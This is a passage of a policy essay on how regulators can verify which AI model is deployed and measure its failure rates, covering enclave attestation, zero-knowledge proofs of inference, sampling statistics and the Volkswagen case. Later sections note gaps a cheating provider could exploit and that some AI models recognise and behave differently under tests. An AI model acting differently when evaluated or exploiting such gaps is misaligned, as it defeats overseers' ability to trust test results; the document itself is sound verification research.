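2. **Signed report.** The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The report also contains a new encryption key for messages to this enclave.
3. **Comparison.** The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and looks for the hashes in a public log of approved software.
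4. **Use.** If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the user's request so that only this enclave can read it.

The log should allow additions but no deletions or edits. A provider that wanted to run different software for one customer would then have to leave a permanent public entry, or the customer's device would not connect.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known example. Apple said in 2024 that the phone refuses to send a request to a server unless the server attests that it is running software listed in the public log. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The phone checks the server automatically before it sends any data, unlike a casino inspector, who visits only occasionally.

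Apple designed the system to keep requests private, even from its own staff. A regulator using attestation to check which model is running would have to make sure the measurement covers the weights, system prompt, filters and sampling settings. A report that covers only the operating system and the serving program would still be valid if the provider loaded a different model.

Users of an enclave also have to trust the chip maker, which could misuse its signing keys to produce reports for software that never ran. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service itself. Schnabl and colleagues had to trust Amazon, whose enclaves they used. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which report to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights.

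Researchers have also broken into enclaves, for example through side channels such as timing, so a regulator would need a way to stop accepting reports from vulnerable versions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks that rely on features inside AI chips. They think evaders could probably get around such checks until research progresses substantially. Their standard is demanding because they have in mind governments determined to hide violations. A regulator dealing with an ordinary company may reasonably accept a chip maker's word, especially if the chip maker is independent of the AI company.

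Attestation adds relatively little overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which the protection reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one. The main practical obstacle is that only some chips support it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's research on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read users' data.

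### Tying a test result to particular weights

An enclave can also run the tests, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test program and questions. The auditor then sends these to the enclave encrypted, and the developer sends the encrypted weights, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a report containing the result and the hashes of the weights, program and questions. The report goes into a public log.

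When a member of the public later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash does not match that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a signed report that links it to the model and its test result. If a company earned a score with one version and released another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, the mismatch would show. The developer also cannot train the model on the test questions, because it never sees them.

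The prototype ran three standard tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with weights compressed to 4 bits. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU. Most of the difference arose because Amazon's enclaves could not use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary use.

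The proposal allows a developer to audit a compressed copy of a model and release the full version, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. But in a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The regulator would know how the two models are related, but the published score would not be for the model that the public uses. The regulator should therefore insist on an audit of the released version.

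### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It also doesn't require the checker to have the weights, unlike Token-DiFR. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the answers. They involve four steps:

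1. **Commit.** The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. **Run.** It runs the model on the user's prompt and keeps a record of the intermediate results.
3. **Prove.** It computes a proof that the committed model produces this answer from this prompt.
4. **Verify.** Anyone who has the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check them with a short program.

Someone can check a computation without repeating it. A simple example is a check on multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose the provider claims that the product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

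The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies *B* by them, which gives (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38). Multiplying *A* by this result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by 2 and 3 should give the same pair, but it gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual way of computing the product takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million.

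The provider must fix its claim before it learns the random numbers, because otherwise it could choose an error that the check would miss. Proof systems usually derive the numbers from a hash of the provider's commitments, so changing the claim changes the numbers. These systems apply related checks to the whole model, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the values so that the proof does not reveal the weights.

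### What the proofs cost

The first proofs covered only small models. ZKML, a system from 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 81 million parameters (essentially the weights). Qu, Sun and colleagues later cut the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds in *zkGPT*. zkLLM, also from 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check it.

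Three systems from November 2026 show the field's progress. Anthropic's FlashProve proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times relative to running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles a 32-billion-parameter model at 41 to 50 times the normal running time and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song's FlashProve-Next is slower for its size but proves something closer to what providers run.

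| System | Model and parameters | Time to produce the proof | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million | 3,652 seconds | Used 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds | Whole-number version of the model |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 22 seconds | Whole-number version of the model |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | By default, proves only the next token |
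| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one reply, plus 120 seconds of preparation | Checks a random sample of the computation |

The times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cut short would pass as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stops. But if a provider used Sable for a closed model, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only open models.

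Song also reports results for two larger models, but neither is evidence that FlashProve-Next can yet produce a complete proof for a model of that size with a reasonable amount of computation. A proof for a 4-billion-parameter model took 160 seconds but checked only six random draws, while the proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model checked 153. A 1.5-second result for a 30-billion-parameter model came from a test of one component of the system, with part of the weights visible. Even for the smallest model, the proof took about 100 times as long as generating the reply.

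### Why exact proofs were awkward

Proof systems work with whole numbers and exact equations, but ordinary language models round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and batch size. Earlier systems therefore replaced the model with a whole-number version that always gives the same result for the same input. The provider then has to offer that version to its users. If it offers the ordinary model instead, the proof is about a model the users are not using, and the provider may be unable to produce a proof even when it ran the model it claimed to run.

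The whole-number version also behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. That loss is small, but a regulator would still have to test the whole-number version separately, because test results for the original do not automatically apply to it.

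FlashProve-Next lets the provider run its normal model and accepts small rounding differences. The serving software records the result of each step, and the provider commits to this record after the reply is complete. For each randomly selected step, the proof recalculates the correct result from the recorded inputs and calculates how much rounding could have changed it. The recorded result must not differ from the correct one by more than that amount.

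In the earlier example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 and gets either 1,000 or 1,010 instead of 1,008. Near 1,000 it rounds to the nearest ten, so each of the two additions can be wrong by at most 5. A checker who allows a total error of 10 accepts both answers and rejects 1,050. FlashProve-Next starts each check from the inputs that the model actually used, so the permitted errors do not accumulate from step to step.

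In Song's tests across five models, none of about 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations exceeded the tolerances. When Song simulated a provider that had compressed the weights to 4 bits, the affected steps typically exceeded the tolerances by a factor of hundreds or more.

However, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI program library, made some honest calculations miss it by a factor of up to 39. Providers would have to switch this setting off. In Song's tests, doing this along with another small change reduced output by about 1–3%. Anyone investigating a failed proof should therefore check the serving software's configuration before accusing the provider of cheating.

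### The gap in FlashProve-Next's guarantee

FlashProve-Next checks only a sample, so its guarantee applies only when the bad share of the computation or of the generated tokens reaches a threshold. Both thresholds are 50% by default. Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass.

The number of random draws follows from the threshold. If half the computation is bad, one draw misses the bad part with probability 1/2, and 105 draws all miss it with probability 1/2<sup>105</sup>. Song assumes that a dishonest provider could make up to 2<sup>64</sup> attempts in the hope of lucky draws. Its overall chance of success is then at most 2<sup>64</sup>/2<sup>105</sup> = 1/2<sup>41</sup>, or about one in two trillion. The system makes 105 draws each for processing the input, computing the reply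 and choosing the tokens, or 315 in total.

The same number of draws protects much less against small changes. If 1% of one part is bad, all 105 draws miss it about 35% of the time, and the provider can try again. Lowering both thresholds to 10% takes 2,073 draws and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

Song defends the default by arguing that realistic ways of saving money affect most of the computation. A provider that switches to a cheaper model, for example, gets every step wrong. Mixing two models to stay below the threshold would mean keeping both in memory and would save less than half the cost. This is a good argument about saving money, but a regulator may also worry about a provider that wants to change particular answers. The guarantee does not cover a change as small as replacing "suitable" with "unsuitable" in an assessment of a job applicant.

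### Proving only a sample of requests

Providers could reduce the computation further by proving only a few of their answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this. The provider commits to a full-precision version of its model. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the scores from which it chose the tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary users, waits for the answers, and only then asks for proof. The provider has to calculate how far its committed scores were from those of the full-precision model and prove that it did so correctly.

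Rounding produces small differences in the scores, while a substituted or compressed model produces large ones more often. Even a test that rarely recognises a dishonest answer can work if the auditor repeats it often enough. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. The number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once is:

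*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

The number of proofs required does not depend on how many requests the service handles, so a provider with a billion users would need no more than a small one. In experiments on four models, the test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from compressed models, and at least 42% of those from smaller substitutes. Keeping the necessary records reduced the provider's output by at most about 1%.

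A single flagged answer could be a false alarm, so Guo and colleagues allow up to three flagged answers among the 3,000 requests audited each day. They calculate that this rule would wrongly reject an honest provider less than once in ten million days. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day and would almost certainly fail within a month. The false-alarm figure comes from a statistical model, because false alarms were too rare to count directly.

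IMMACULATE assumes that a provider that cheats does so on at least 10% of requests. It would therefore probably miss a provider that uses a different model only for a small group of customers, or a fault as rare as Anthropic's 2025 routing bug was at first. It also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor, so regulators would need varied accounts and realistic questions.

Guo and colleagues present IMMACULATE as a method that does not need trusted hardware, but their prototype runs the proof step in an Intel enclave, so it still depends on a chip maker. This step runs 400 to 900 times more slowly than the model normally does. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave but would need more computation per audited request, which may be acceptable for a few thousand requests.

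### A valid proof about an unsafe model

Regulators or customers would have to persuade or compel providers to use any of these methods. Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. The EU's Annex IV does not require a hash of the weights, so a regulator would have to ask for a commitment separately. It should ask when the developer runs the documented tests, because a commitment made after release could refer to different weights. Every later proof would then be valid for a model that the developer never tested.

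Proof that the documented model ran does not show that the model is safe or accurate. If Amazon had committed to its CV-screening tool and proved that every result came from it, each proof could have been valid while the tool continued to disadvantage women. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, even if inspectors of an international agreement can verify that a model scores below a limit on a particular test, someone still has to establish that the limit addresses the danger. Proving how a model will behave on untried inputs is a separate, harder problem.

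## Measuring behaviour that varies from run to run

Once a regulator knows that the documented model is the one in use, it can measure how that model behaves. A developer might state in its documentation that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to medical questions. Fifty safe answers in a row would be weak evidence for this, because a chatbot that fails 1 time in 100 would usually produce the same result. The regulator has to estimate the failure rate from many answers, and the rarer the documented failure is, the more answers it needs.

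### How many trials a failure rate requires

The calculation is the same as for the number of requests in an IMMACULATE audit. A system that fails on a fraction *p* of independent trials gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5% at the documented limit:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

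To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a regulator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. If one failure occurs, the regulator needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence.

The test often rejects good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the rate the limit allows, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,000.

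For more common failures, the regulator usually wants to know whether the true rate is higher than the documented one. Suppose the file states a rate *p*<sub>0</sub> of 1%, and the regulator wants to detect a true rate *p*<sub>1</sub> of 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting an accurate file and wants an 80% chance of catching the higher rate. The standard formula is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]² ≈ 792

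The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% chance of catching the higher rate. In 800 trials, the regulator would expect 8 failures if the file's 1% figure is right and 16 if the true rate is 2%, and it would reject the file's figure at 13 or more. The formula is an approximation, and the exact risk of a false alarm at that threshold is about 6%, while the exact chance of catching a 2% rate is about 81%.

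Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. Telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 63,000 trials.

### The Texas settlement over hospital software

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the company had advertised a hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false content presented as fact. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and deceptive. Pieces, which settled with the state in 2024, denied this.

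To support such a figure with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no hallucination of the relevant kind. Pieces had enough summaries, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking them is slow. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work. Someone looking only for severe errors could go faster, but would still need about 25 years at ten times the speed.

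Refuting the figure would have taken much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a check of 3,000 summaries would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one hallucination. If the advertised rate were true, that chance would have been only 3%, so finding even one would have been good evidence against the advertised rate.

In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave its "severe hallucination rate" as less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and wrote it as "<.001" in the summary at the top. The attorney general's complaint concerned a rate of less than 0.001%, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). A percent sign mistakenly added to "<.001" could explain the hundredfold difference, as could a real improvement or a narrower definition of "severe". In a million summaries, the first rate would mean fewer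 than 1,000 severe errors and the second fewer than 10.

A regulator would also need to know what the company counted. The press release credits the low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", so the figure may describe summaries that people had already corrected. The regulator would equally need to know where the company drew the line between severe and minor errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classification of errors for medical summaries, which would let two checkers count errors by the same definitions.

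Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose its accuracy measurements in its marketing and tell customers about harms and misuses it knows of or could reasonably know of. It may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy or how it measured that accuracy. These duties run through 2029, and the state monitors Pieces periodically. Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement imposed no fine.

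### Ten repeats of one prompt are not ten trials

The sample sizes above assume independent trials. A regulator with 80 test prompts could collect 800 answers by sending each prompt ten times, but a model that fails a prompt once will often fail it again, so the repeats provide little new information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of repeats per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. ρ is 0 if a failure on one try doesn't help predict the result of the next, and 1 if every repeat of a prompt gives the same result. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

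Recent data suggest that failures on repeated tries can be very highly correlated. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed a single try 2.2% of the time and four tries out of four 2.1% of the time. If the tries were independent, it would have failed all four about once in four million times.

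These figures imply a correlation of about 0.95. With ten repeats, the design effect is 1 + (9 × 0.95) = 9.55, so the regulator's 800 answers would provide about as much information as 84 independent trials, barely more than the 80 it would get by sending each prompt once. Weaker models failed less consistently, but even at a correlation of 0.5, ten repeats of a prompt would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent trials.

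Rewording a question helps much more than repeating it. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four that differed in details such as names or layout. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within a group was only 0.09 to 0.20, so four related questions gave as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent ones. A tester with a fixed budget should spend it on new questions, and on variants when new questions run out. Testers still need repeats to find out whether the same person would get the same answer twice.

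Independent questions also have to come from the right population. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% is not its failure rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, a regulator would draw requests at random from the system's logs, if the logs contain them.

Marking errors can also outnumber the failures being measured when the failure rate is low. Kelly and colleagues used another model to mark the answers, then audited the ones marked wrong. About 3% of these were possibly right, or 0.3% of all answers. That error is small for a benchmark, but it is three times a documented failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A regulator checking such a rate therefore needs people to confirm each apparent failure and check a sample of the apparent successes.

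### One correct answer, or a correct answer every time

On a single try, the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models on a single try also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

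The lower figure depends heavily on the number of tries, which was 16. If GPT-6.2 Astra has to answer a question correctly four times, it scores 97.5%, almost the same as on a single try. Readers therefore learn little from a company's claim of "consistent" accuracy unless the company gives the number of tries.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) found a similar drop in tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting terms from fund documents. It tested 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, three times each at temperature zero. In 57 of them, the tool completed at least one case without error, which is what a buyer might see in a demonstration. Only 32 also met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across all runs and identical answers on repeats. Inaccuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures, and the other three failed only because their answers changed. The study is small,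 and the stricter standard is Ahuja's own.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The Act does not specify over how many tries a system must be consistent. A provider that declares 97% accuracy would normally mean that the system gets 97% of cases right when it tries each one once, and an official should probably read the figure that way unless the file defines it differently.

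Neither single-try accuracy nor consistency over repeated tries is enough by itself. Two CV-sorting tools might each wrongly reject 3% of qualified applicants. The first always rejects the same people, perhaps because they describe their experience in an unusual way. The second rejects people at random, and would probably accept them if they applied again. Both are 97% accurate on a single try. Over 16 tries, the first treats 97% of qualified applicants correctly every time and the second only 61%, so the first would get a higher consistency score even though it rejects the same people every time. An official should ask for both figures, and for a description of the people or questions on which the tool fails repeatedly.

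### Fixed pass marks and "appropriate" accuracy

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which later contributed to a national standard. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

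Two further banks test refusals. The provider draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Without the second limit, a model that refused everything would pass.

Anyone with the records can tell whether a provider met these numbers, which helps enforcement. But a 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a mildly rude answer counts as much as a dangerous one. Chance also affects the result, so a service whose true rate is 89% would pass about 17% of the time. If its provider could repeat the test in private with fresh questions and report only the best result, ten attempts would give it about an 84% chance of passing. A rule that sets a pass mark should therefore also set the number of attempts.

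Providers write their own question banks and can run the assessment themselves, so they can choose easy questions or train the model on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system approved on a strategically designed set of tests may have abilities and risks quite different from those its score implies. An authority could avoid much of this problem by keeping its own secret questions.

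The AI Act doesn't set a single numerical pass mark, which would suit some uses and not others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists several provisions of the Act that involve benchmarks, including Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage their development. Until there are accepted benchmarks, companies have to set their own pass marks. The large European bank behind *VERA* divides its models' scores into bands at 0.40 and 0.70, which the paper acknowledges are policy choices that do not come from the Act. Another bank could choose 0.80 and reject a model that the first one approves.

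Choosing the pass mark is also pointless if the sample is too small. In one review at the bank, a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. The score was based on ten answers, but finding that out meant searching a 209-line log. If five of the ten were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 19% to 81%, which overlaps all three of the bank's bands.

Verification depends more on someone writing down the figure before the test than on who picks it. A regulator can check a figure that the provider declared under Article 15 just as well as one from a Chinese standard.

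### Letting an authority set the failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a two-stage test. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The paper compares this to a speed limit, which reflects a decision about how many accidents society will tolerate. In the second stage, a statistical method gives an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the rate the authority set.

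The paper's example is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours borrowed from aviation. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Take a picture of a pedestrian that the system recognises, and make many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or a scratched lens.
2. For each copy, record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these figures follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, transform them mathematically and check again.
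4. Use the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to cause a mistake.
5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the test, but it relies on the bell curve being accurate far from the average. A one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand copies rarely includes one even four standard deviations away. The check in the third step therefore cannot confirm the part of the curve that the estimate depends on.

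The margin in the fifth step is a bigger obstacle. The paper calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution, and says that a developer can use the formula to work out the sample size in advance, but doesn't give the result. For a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the formula requires log(100) / (2 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)²), or about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> pictures. At a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is far fewer but still infeasible for most systems.

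The braking example contains no measurements, and the evidence for the method comes from much less demanding tests. On small networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough to check a claim of 94%, but the error is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion limit. The typing-error data also often failed the check for a normal distribution, in which case, according to the paper, the formal guarantee no longer holds.

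The method also leaves out deliberate attacks and some other failures. It starts from pictures that the system already recognises, so a brake that missed 5% of pedestrians in clear weather could still get an excellent result. The method does not need the weights, but it does need the system's confidence in each possible answer, which a chatbot's users normally do not see.

The first stage is still a good idea and does not depend on the second. An authority could set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for a particular error in a particular use, and a tester could check it with 3,000 independent trials, without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. No practical number of black-box tests is enough to check a limit as low as one in a billion.

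### Why medicines are an imperfect model

One could object that AI needs only trials as good as those for medicines, since regulators already deal with opaque and variable products. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, yet researchers still do not fully understand how they work, and the same dose can affect two patients differently. Regulators nevertheless approve medicines on the evidence of clinical trials.

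Clinical trials offer a good answer to some of the more sweeping criticism of AI testing, because they predict a medicine's average effect without a complete theory of how it works. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that tests predict real performance only where people understand the causes involved. Physics explains why a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand one at a lower speed, whereas nobody knows which variables affect an AI model's output. *Bounding the Black Box* cites that paper's finding that small changes of format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Clinical trials work without a full understanding of causes because researchers test a fixed product on people who resemble its future users. A trial can provide the same kind of evidence about an AI system that meets these conditions, as a fixed version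 of a program that looks for tumours in breast scans might.

Many AI systems do not meet them, for three reasons.

A chatbot may change every few weeks, whereas a pill contains the same molecule for decades and a laboratory can confirm this for each batch. *Bounding the Black Box* would require a new test after every material update and points out that software can run the test. Retesting this often is realistic where software can also mark the answers, but not where a clinician needs 92 minutes to mark each one.

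People use a general-purpose chatbot for tax advice, poetry and questions about chest pains, so there is no single population of requests to sample. A failure rate for "all uses" would change whenever users' habits changed. Regulators approve a medicine, by contrast, for a particular condition, dose and group of patients, and the doctors who can depart from this are trained to make that decision. For chatbots, regulators can test particular uses, such as answers about medicine doses, and restrict their conclusions to those uses.

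Some users deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. If one prompt in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt, but a user who finds one can send it every day and post it online. This risk is better measured by how many skilled attackers got past the safeguards, and how long they took, than by an average failure rate. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which can make the results unreliable.

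Even drug trials miss rare harms. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among 3,000 volunteers, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after approval. The AI Act's duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents have the same purpose.

### Who wins when the test is inconclusive

The burden of proof also differs between medicines and advertising. The maker of a new medicine has to show that it works and is acceptably safe, so an unclear trial result normally keeps it off the market. In a false advertising case, the accuser normally has to prove the accusation, so an unclear result favours the company.

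Consider again a documented failure rate of 1% and a test with 800 independent trials. Depending on who has to prove what, the same result can lead to opposite decisions:

| Failures in 800 trials | What the result supports | If the regulator must prove the rate is above 1% | If the firm must prove the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The rate is below 1% | Firm wins | Firm wins |
| 4 to 12 | Neither conclusion | Firm wins | Regulator wins |
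| 13 or more | The rate is above 1% | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |

The middle row covers many realistic cases. If the true rate is 1.5%, which is 50% above the documented 1%, a regulator with the burden of proof would fail to show that the rate is above 1% in 58% of cases. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the documented rate, a firm with the burden of proof would fail to show that the rate is below 1% in about 57% of cases.

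More trials shrink the middle row, so the burden of proof also determines who has a reason to pay for them. If the firm with a true rate of 0.5% bears the burden, it could raise its chance of success to 80% by running about 2,000 trials instead of 800. If the regulator has to prove its case, the firm gains nothing from a larger test and may prefer to limit the number of requests it allows.

Courts do not generally require 95% confidence. In most American civil cases, the state needs to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and it can combine test results with other evidence, such as internal emails or a contradictory press release. A result of 11 or 12 failures could still help the state win a case.

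The AI Act puts the initial burden of demonstrating compliance on providers of high-risk systems, although most of them will assess their own compliance. Under California's SB 53, the state would have to show that a developer's statement was materially false or misleading. The Pieces settlement falls between the two because it forbids "unsubstantiated" claims as well as false ones. If the company claimed a new error rate of 1 in 100,000, Texas could object without checking 3,000 summaries itself. It could ask the company to produce the 300,000 summaries it had checked to support the claim.

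## Examining the model and its developer

A failure rate measured in tests applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Car regulators relied on this assumption for years, until measurements on the road showed that some approved cars behaved quite differently than they had in tests.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the early 2010s, Volkswagen's diesel cars were approved for sale in Europe and the United States and passed the official laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. These tests run a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the test, turned the emission controls fully on during it, and turned them down on the road.

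The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in real traffic. In 2013 the researchers drove three cars fitted with portable gas analysers on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed emissions tests in a Californian state laboratory.

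The road measurements revealed the difference but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after the state and federal regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models, Volkswagen admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

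European law had banned such software since 2007, but the approval tests took place in laboratories. Since September 2017 new models have also had to pass a test on public roads, a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways with portable analysers on board. The EU at first let diesel cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and later reduced this allowance. Since 2020 member states have also had to test cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

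An AI regulator can copy part of this by testing the public product from ordinary accounts. But a gas analyser measures a car's exhaust correctly whatever the car's software does, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring a chatbot's objectives.

### AI models sometimes recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one record of each kind, the model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 paper on how to authorise AI systems, cites this result.

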